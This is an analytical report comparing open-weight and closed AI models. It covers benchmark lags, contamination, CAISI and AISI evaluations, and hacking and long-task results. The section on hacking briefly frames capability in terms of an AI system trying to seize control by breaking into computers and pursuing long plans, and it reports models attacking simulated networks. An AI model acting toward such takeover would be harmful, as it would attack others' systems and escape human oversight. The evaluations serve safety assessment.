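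The evidence for halving is thin because three eras allow only two comparisons, and the latest one depends on which model marks the start of the agentic era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' own benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis starts the era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third. The choice of starting model also matters on the ECI, where Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days before Opus 4.5.

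Their account of cycles is more persuasive than the halving of the lag. At the start of an era, one company finds a new method and jumps ahead. Others work out what it did, partly by training on its models' outputs, and the gap closes until the next jump. If this is right, a falling lag late in an era is normal and gives no reason to expect it to reach zero. The team also reports that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on the team's agentic benchmarks, but the team's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

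Item response theory partly addresses the objection about eras. The ECI can compare old and new models that took different tests, and benchmarks that have become too easy have little effect on how new models rank. But it still assumes that one number can describe a model. Lee reports that when GPT-6 Astra had an overall ECI of 166, it scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. If the frontier shifts from mathematics to software, the same overall score will represent a different mix of skills.

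### Claims that the lag is disappearing

In June 2026 a chart of the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index was circulating on Twitter. Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to it and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. The forecast was partly a joke, and Dborin then undermined it by repeating the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them had stayed flat at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other tests had grown moderately.

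Raschka's 93-day figure for 3 December comes from the Progress Index, but the forecast was about the Intelligence Index. Open-weight models had not caught up on that index either, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 12 points behind in late October.

The forecast that the lag would reach zero by 3 December already looked ambitious in June. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag on the Intelligence Index fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. In under 18 months, open-weight developers had made the progress that took closed developers 24 months, a pace about 1.4 times as fast. To catch up by 3 December, they would have had to make up the remaining 3.4 months and match five and a half months of new progress in only five and a half months, which required a pace 1.6 times that of closed developers.

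Even the fall from 9.8 months may be partly an artifact. The 9.8-month figure depends on DeepSeek V3 being level with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. But in Epoch AI's October 2025 ECI data, DeepSeek V3 scored 132.3, well above Claude 3 Opus's 126.8, and closed models passed DeepSeek V3's level only on 12 September 2024, with OpenAI's first reasoning models. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 lagged by about three and a half months, almost the same as GLM-5.2 in 2026.

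The most likely reason for the difference is the one SemiAnalysis gives for separating eras. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the 2026 version of the index to every model, and warns that models from 2023 score so low on today's hard tests that their order is unreliable. The same problem could affect DeepSeek V3, though it is a little newer. If it inflates that model's lag, a trend line starting there would slope downward even if the true lag had not shrunk.

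Other estimates do not show a steady decline. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, although the first figure covers almost three years and the second only five months. *How far behind are open models*, Ihle's comparison of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

Fitted trends also depend on the index. When scaling01 drew separate trend lines for Chinese and American models in July, the lines for the Intelligence Index were 2.9 months apart and met in late 2027. On the ECI they were 6.1 months apart and never met. From the ECI trend, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would reach the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027. Anthropic launched that model in April 2026, so the lag would be 11 months, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months.

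## Why public and private tests give different lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro still had no ECI a month after its release in late April 2026, but several organisations tested it in other ways. Their results range from two to eight months behind the frontier. The organisations all count back from roughly the same date, so most of the spread must come from the tests they used.

### Six estimates for one model

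DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with closed models on many benchmarks, most of them public. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, has scores on 21 of them. V4 Pro beat it on eight, lost by less than two points on another eight, and lost by two points or more on five. CAISI derived the two-month lag from these figures.

DeepSeek's own claims were more modest. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model beat GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". On DeepSeek's internal agent tests, V4 Pro approached the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

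| Tests | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published results, as CAISI reads them | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Standard reasoning benchmarks, in *DeepSeek-V4* | between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks, by AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
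| Attacks on simulated networks, by AISI | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks in five domains, by CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

The 2.2-month lag on the Intelligence Index was the shortest that *How far behind is open-source AI?* had recorded for any leading open-weight model. By another measure, the same release looked like a model from the previous summer.

### CAISI's evaluation

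CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and reports that it finalized the list before seeing any results. It describes two of the nine as held out and uncontaminated, meaning that the questions should not have appeared in models' training data. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. An agent must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the new version. The other is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, which only a few outside parties may have seen.

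| Benchmark | Domain | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software | no | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
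| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |

On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro scored within 7 points of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same week. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On the other three benchmarks, V4 Pro was 33 to 39 points behind.

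CAISI combined the scores with a simple form of item response theory, on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and V4 Pro got 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies its odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1. GPT-5.5 would then solve the same task about 93% of the time, and Opus 4.6 about 75%.

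These odds apply to a single task. A whole benchmark also includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither solves, so average scores differ by less. Even on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where the two models were furthest apart, GPT-5.5's overall odds of success were only about five times V4 Pro's.

CAISI estimated the lag by fitting 35 models and 16 benchmarks together and plotting each model's ability against its release date. V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, in August 2025. American models in general led Chinese ones by about the same amount.

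CAISI's result depends heavily on how it weighted the benchmarks. It gave each domain a fifth of the total weight and divided that equally among the domain's benchmarks. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each counted for a fifth. PortBench was one of two in its domain, so it counted for a tenth. V4 Pro did worst on these three benchmarks, which together carried about half the weight, while the three mathematics tests shared a fifth.

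On the other six benchmarks, CAISI's results look much like DeepSeek's. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four and trailed it by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-Bench Verified. Someone who saw only those six results would also have put V4 Pro about two months behind.

V4 Pro outscored GPT-5, its supposed equal, on four of these tests: 74% to 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% to 87% on GPQA, 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME and 96% to 92% on SMT 2025. The GPT-5 scores come from CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI may have changed its settings before it tested V4 Pro. If it did not change them much, the match with GPT-5 must come from the remaining tests, above all the three on which V4 Pro did badly. Neither table gives GPT-5's scores on those three.

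### Private tests or harder tests

CAISI's table only partly supports the conclusion that V4 Pro does well on questions its developers could see and badly on the rest. V4 Pro's worst result was on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from an Arizona State University platform. V4 Pro also did well on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, although DeepSeek did not report results for any of these four.

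Those four tests ask short questions with definite answers. The mathematics tests were also too easy to show much of a lag, since every model in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90% on each of them.

The two software benchmarks are the cleanest comparison of a public and a private test, because CAISI ran both with the same basic agent program. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench. GPT-5.5 still had room to score higher on the public test, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 90% on it in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The same assessment gives margins of error on PortBench of about 5 points for V4 Pro and 3 for GPT-5.5, far too small to explain a 34-point difference.

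However, PortBench also produces large gaps between closed models. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% to 81%, but lost on PortBench, 61% to 78%. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper closed model from OpenAI that CAISI also tested, scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, 41% on PortBench and 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, all within three points of V4 Pro. So a model can do well on familiar tests and badly on PortBench without being Chinese or open-weight.

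Part of the pattern may therefore be due to something that cheaper and trailing models both lack. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones, and reports that people in the industry call the missing quality "big model smell". V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token.

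CAISI's earlier evaluations found the widest gaps on long practical tasks. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model led on almost every benchmark, with the largest leads in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

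Kimi K2 Thinking showed the same unevenness two months later. In CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and scored slightly higher on SMT 2025. But on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, it solved 40% while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. That gap cannot be explained by the test being private.

### The lag across 17 benchmarks

Ihle's comparison of open-weight and closed models, which covers eight private benchmarks and nine public ones, offers broader evidence that keeping a benchmark private affects the measured lag. Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. In both groups, the gap has grown since its low point around January 2025. Because the two groups share no benchmarks, this growth is less likely to be a result of which tests were chosen.

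The lag on private benchmarks is nearly twice the lag on public ones, but the two groups also differ in subject. Ihle sorted the benchmarks by subject and found the longest lag in reasoning. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the data cannot separate the effect of subject from the effect of secrecy.

The quality of the data varies too. For some private tests, including WeirdML and SimpleBench, a single team or organisation ran every model, whereas many of the scores on several public tests came from the models' developers. About 70% of the results for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, came from companies' technical reports, and the companies gave their models different instructions. Open and closed developers both reported such scores, so it is unclear whether this makes the measured lag longer or shorter.

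Results on other unusual tests mostly agree with the longer figure. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a furniture assembly test based on 60 photographs of three IKEA builds. Few developers would have had reason to train for this test. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests on which open-weight models are very far behind, but adds that they do unexpectedly well on many other obscure benchmarks. Open-weight models therefore do not always lag far behind on unfamiliar tests.

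### Contamination and training towards tests

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, since developers collect text from much of the internet and people discuss popular benchmarks there. The model can then repeat an answer without being able to solve the problem.

A little memorisation can noticeably shorten a measured lag. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to 10% of all its questions. It would otherwise have failed 40% of the memorised questions, so memorisation adds 4 points to its score. If the frontier gains 2 points a month on that benchmark, the model appears two months closer than it is. If closed models had memorised as much, the lag would not change. Contamination therefore shortens the lag on public tests only if open-weight models have more of it or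 gain more from it.

Developers can also train a model for a test without using its questions. A company that wants a better score on a programming benchmark can create thousands of similar tasks, let the model attempt them, and reward the attempts that pass an automatic check. The model learns a real skill, but the skill may be narrower than readers would infer from the score.

Lambert describes a market that makes this easier for trailing developers. The leading American labs pay very large sums for new "environments", sets of practice tasks with a way to grade them. Trailing labs, often in China, buy the same material later at a steep discount. Lambert expects the Chinese labs to keep up on a well-known index as long as someone can build an environment that imitates its tests. They would have to do the expensive work themselves for any kind of task that nobody sells environments for yet.

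Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American labs do, because they want to be seen as close behind the leaders. But Lambert considers their models strong and calls it naive to attribute their results to this focus alone. In July 2026, Clark suspected that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also been tuned for benchmarks, after noticing some brittleness in it. Clark works for Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, and offers this as an impression rather than a measurement.

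The evidence for both explanations is indirect, because DeepSeek does not publish its training data. V4 Pro's results are better explained by training towards familiar kinds of task than by memorisation. It did well on FrontierScience but poorly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, though both are public. If memorised answers were the main cause, it should have done well on both.

Keeping a benchmark private prevents memorisation better than it prevents training on similar tasks. Developers train on the same kinds of tasks that benchmark authors choose, because a computer can grade them. Ihle therefore speculates that open-weight models are even further behind on real work than on private tests.

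### Learning from users

Closed developers may also learn more from the people who use their models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open-weight models with similar scores. People bring constantly changing problems from their jobs to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and the developers could use that feedback in training. But when a company runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, DeepSeek doesn't necessarily see the company's requests.

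This would help explain why a model can match another on standard exercises but lose track of a long, untidy project. It is hard to test because the supposed advantage lies in qualities that benchmarks measure poorly. Interconnects presents it as a belief about where closed labs will pull ahead, and does not estimate the lag in months.

### Hosting faults and exposed questions

Two other problems could make the lag on private tests look too long. The first is faulty hosting of open-weight models. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and rent the model from another company that promises not to store the questions. Ihle warns that such companies sometimes run a model with small, hard-to-detect faults that lower its scores. Closed models do not have this problem, since their developers control how they run.

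CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on rented processors, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, instead of relying on an outside host. It then reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which would probably have exposed a serious fault in this setup. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so this check might miss a fault that appears only after hours of work as an agent.

The second problem is that a "private" test may not be private from the developers of closed models. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines but has to send the questions to a closed model through an online service. Ihle notes that OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath and that testing through such services has exposed some ARC-AGI questions. If a closed developer benefited from seeing the questions, its models would have passed thresholds earlier than their abilities warranted, and the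 open-weight lag would look longer than it is.

Nobody has measured either effect. Hosting faults cannot explain much of CAISI's result, and exposed questions are a more plausible problem for ARC-AGI-2 than for PortBench. Both would lengthen the lag on private tests, while training towards known tests shortens the lag on public ones, so the best estimate lies between the two. V4 Pro's lag seems to be about eight months on long or unfamiliar work, and closer to two months on short questions of a familiar type.

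### Objections to CAISI's method

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that three tests account for V4 Pro's large deficit. They object that CAISI ran only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and estimated the rest, that PortBench is private to CAISI, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

None of these objections would close the gap. CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores may not be comparable with the leaderboard's, but CAISI used one scoring rule for all the models in its own table. V4 Pro's hacking score of 32% was an estimate, but even with the 39% that GLM-5.2 later got on CTF-Archive-Diamond in CAISI's tests, V4 Pro would still have been more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5. The objection to PortBench's secrecy is harder to answer, because secrecy protects the questions but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

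Brand and Lambert also criticise CAISI's harness, the program that lets a model run commands and shows it the results. CAISI gave every model the same basic harness and a fixed budget of tokens, whereas developers train their models in richer harnesses such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert would let each model use the harness and instructions that suit it best. The company Gradient instead compares models only on closed tests with a fixed harness, because it wants to measure the model and not the software around it.

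SWE-Bench Verified gives some idea of how much the test set-up matters. *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores of 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, but in CAISI's set-up they scored 74% and 79%, a five-point gap. AISI, which also made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models, thinks it probably underestimates them slightly. An effect of that size is worth correcting, but it is much smaller than the 34-point gap on PortBench.

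The statistics also call for caution. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that the standard tools for item response theory were made for human exams, while AI benchmarks typically have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may form clusters. CAISI's analysis had 35 models. CAISI's version of the method also gives each model a single overall score, which describes V4 Pro poorly because the model was level with Opus 4.6 on one set of tests and far below it on another. Its score therefore depends heavily on how much each set counts.

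CAISI's July assessment no longer listed ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on browser software. The assessment placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight benchmarks they shared, and 7 points higher on the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond. Some of the reduction in the lag from eight months to six may therefore come from the change in tests.

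The critics disagree with each other about the true gap. Brand and Lambert cite a lag of three to seven months on the ECI since R1's release, but Brand thinks the best open-weight models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

### CAISI's possible interest in the result

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to lead. NIST, its parent agency, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. An evaluator in that position could favour American models without falsifying scores, for instance by choosing subjects they are strong in or by looking harder for faults in a test when they do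 badly on it.

CAISI says it fixed its benchmarks in advance, which would prevent it from dropping tests after seeing the results. Outsiders have only its word for this, and the initial choice could still have been slanted. But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. When it tested GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own instructions for the mathematics problems, without which scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. It judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, and AISI found the same on short hacking tasks using its own tests.

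The most useful check comes from Chinese reviewers, who have no obvious stake in an American lead. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translated several of their reviews, and said the gap felt larger than DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months. One blogger tried V4 Pro on four software projects and praised its broad knowledge of programming, but found that it sometimes dropped details on large projects. A reminder and a round or two of testing almost always fixed this. Another reviewer, BusinessAlert, thought V4 Pro was unlikely to take a leading role in real programming work. These impressions come from only a few tasks, but they match PortBench's finding that V4 Pro is weaker on substantial software projects than its public scores suggest.

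## The lag on hacking and long tasks

An overall lag is a poor guide to whether one developer or AI system could resist another. One that tried to seize control would need to break into other people's computers, keep intruders out of its own, and carry out long plans without help. Skill at competition mathematics would matter much less, but in CAISI's overall score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, three mathematics tests together counted for as much as hacking. A model that scored 90% in mathematics and 30% in hacking would have the same average across those two subjects as a model that scored 60% in both, even though the second would be a much stronger rival in such a contest.

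A model's overall lag can overstate or understate its lag on hacking. CAISI placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 six months behind the frontier overall but four months behind on hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on general indexes in July 2026, but then did badly when the British and American institutes tested its hacking.

Hacking tests also only approximate a contest between attacker and defender, because in all the tests below a model works alone against software or a simulated network that no other AI is defending. Some of the skill would carry over to defence, since someone who can find a flaw can also report it for repair. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), Z.ai and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects.

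### Short tasks and a simulated network

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag on hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require someone with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, overall and at each level. Those two were released in February, so the lag was four months. When AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and a larger token budget, GLM-5.2 was still closest to the same two closed models.

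The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks, though the other networks gave broadly similar results.

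Both lags are at or below the short end of the six-to-ten-month range AISI found in earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI warned against using the new figures as a forecast because closed models had just made one of the largest jumps it had ever recorded. No model had completed all 32 steps before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, completed them in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11. Its backward-looking lag of four to seven months did not reflect the jump.

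### Kimi K3 and the leading models of July

Kimi K3 was the next open-weight model to attempt the network. In the joint UK AISI / CAISI test, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole network once in ten runs, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

These results support two very different lags. Measured by the first complete run, Kimi K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview, which was the first model to manage one, in April. But ten runs are too few to establish that the two models were equally good. Kimi K3 succeeded once and Mythos Preview three times. If the models were equal, Kimi K3 would still fall at least that far behind by chance nearly 30% of the time, so the result fits both a small difference and a large one. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between Kimi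 K3 and the best American model, which succeeded seven times. If those two models were equal, a shortfall at least that large would occur about 1% of the time.

The joint test also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, or exploit, and gets partial marks for progress. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76% for the leading American models. A full exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 produced none, so all of its marks were for partial progress, while the American models produced full exploits for an average of 20 flaws.

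The institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3, but CAISI's earlier scores imply that it was more than three months behind at building exploits. GPT-5.5 had scored 41% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI released it 95 days before Kimi K3's weights were due. The institutes called their assessment preliminary because Kimi K3's hosting limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do.

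The Decoder suggested that distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Anthropic blocks answers to advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would gain little of this skill. If that is right, distillation narrows the lag on general benchmarks more than on hacking. A trailing developer could still train the skill directly, as Z.ai did next.

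### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 had no lag at all on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws. It scored 84.5%, which put it above Claude Fable 5 and just ahead of the 83.8% that ChinaTechNews gives for Claude Mythos 5. It did less well on ExploitBench, where a model has to build the attack as well:

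| Model | Announced | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 21% and 24% | CAISI and UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54% | ChinaTechNews, from Z.ai's launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57% | CAISI |
| Leading American models, average | by July 2026 | 76% | Shen |

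GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Mythos Preview 57%, but the scores come from different testers. GLM-5.2's two scores, published two weeks apart, show that a difference of about 3 points between testers means little. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, summarised the result as near parity. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that such models need stronger safeguards, so it has some interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but no obvious interest in presenting a rival's model as nearly equal to its own.

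In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues. The security company Irregular reached a similar view in October. GLM-5.3 failed ten of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios every time but completed the other three at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

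Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates GLM-5.3's lag using a version of Epoch AI's capability index that includes only security tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162, while Mythos Preview scored 165. By October the closed frontier had reached 171, though Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

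Much of the difference between the lag of six to seven months and the four months AISI had found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks comes from the date of comparison. Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for nearly two months. Z.ai planned to release the weights at the end of August, about four months after GPT-5.5, so GLM-5.3 lagged by roughly four months on Epoch AI's scale on its release day. By October the lag had grown to six months because no better open-weight model had appeared on the index.

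### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most recent estimate is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, the institute compared the two models on three new simulated networks with better security than the old one. It chose Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier of June 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the scores:

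| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protections, starting inside | 3 of 10 runs complete; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 runs complete; step 19 on average |
| Harder version, starting outside | 1 of 10 runs complete | none complete; best run reached step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no known weakness | none complete in 12 runs | none complete in 12 runs |

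Kimi K3.1 Pro did slightly better on the first two networks, but by no more than a run or so, which could easily be luck. AISI says it did too few runs to rule out modest differences between the models.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, and published its weights in November. AISI therefore concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July. This meant that open-weight models had made much the same jump in ability as closed models, a few months later. In July the best open-weight model in AISI's study could not finish the old network, which had no working security tools. By December an open-weight model could sometimes take over a network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine.

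Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed on the third network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed, Faisal reports. Astra was already available when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. An open-weight model could therefore match the frontier of June and still fail at something the frontier of October did reliably. In a contest, that difference in ability might matter more than the lag in months.

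None of the three networks had active defenders, human or automated, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore apply to attacks on a company that has taken precautions but doesn't monitor its network for attacks, as another AI developer probably would.

### Time horizons

Hacking is one kind of long task. The research organisation METR studies long tasks more generally, mostly in software. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time.

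The only recent estimate of the open-weight lag on this measure comes from Mozilla, which fitted its own trends to METR's data and got 4.4 months. At any given date, by this estimate, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model of the same date would have had one of about seven. To turn the ratio into months, one asks how long closed models took to lengthen their horizon by that much. Mozilla found that closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months, and a factor of 1.74 is log₂(1.74) = 0.8 doublings:

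lag = 5.5 months × 0.8 = 4.4 months

The lag in months depends on the doubling time as much as on the ratio. If closed horizons doubled every four months, the same ratio would mean a lag of only 3.2 months. The lag would be shorter because the closed models had needed less time to pull ahead, not because the open-weight models were any better.

Mozilla also found a shorter doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. This is a straight-line forecast, like Dborin's half-joking one, and deserves the same caution. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's, and adding one model can greatly change a trend fitted to a few open-weight models.

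METR has tested a few open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. All three date from late 2024 or 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how far today's leading open-weight models lag the frontier.

### Skill, persistence or testing effort

GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short hacking tasks and almost seven on the network. The longer lag on the network could mean that the model lacked a skill the later steps needed, that it had the skills but lost track of a long job, or that the testers did not get its best performance. AISI says that its data cannot separate the first two explanations. A follow-up test could do so by starting the model just before the step where it usually stalls. If it then succeeded, that would suggest it had the skills but lost track of the job.

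Some of AISI's results suggest that GLM-5.2 fell behind Opus 4.6 because it was less persistent, rather than less skilled. It matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks of every difficulty and kept pace with it on the network as far as step 11. A model with the same skills should have continued to keep pace. But only eight of the short tasks were at expert level, and they may not have tested the skills needed after step 11.

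Long chains of steps exaggerate small differences in reliability. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will finish 32 steps in 52% of runs, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will finish in only 19%. This helps explain why scores on the network are so far apart, but it does not explain a longer lag in months, because an older closed model with 95% reliability would have the same trouble finishing.

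The timing of model releases explains part of the difference between the two tests. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models that had already been released, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out less than three months apart. If GLM-5.2 was slightly weaker than Opus 4.6 on the network, its measured lag would jump from four months to almost seven. The two results are therefore only one Anthropic model release apart, which may reflect a small difference in ability.

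Other evidence on long tasks is mixed. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months for the lag in time horizons is close to the four months Epoch AI found for capabilities in general, which suggests no special weakness on long tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of about four and a half months was measured entirely on simulated networks, so the lag on long attacks need not be longer than the lag on short tasks. But Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 assignments from its own work, the open-weight models had difficulty even with well-defined tasks that suited the closed models.

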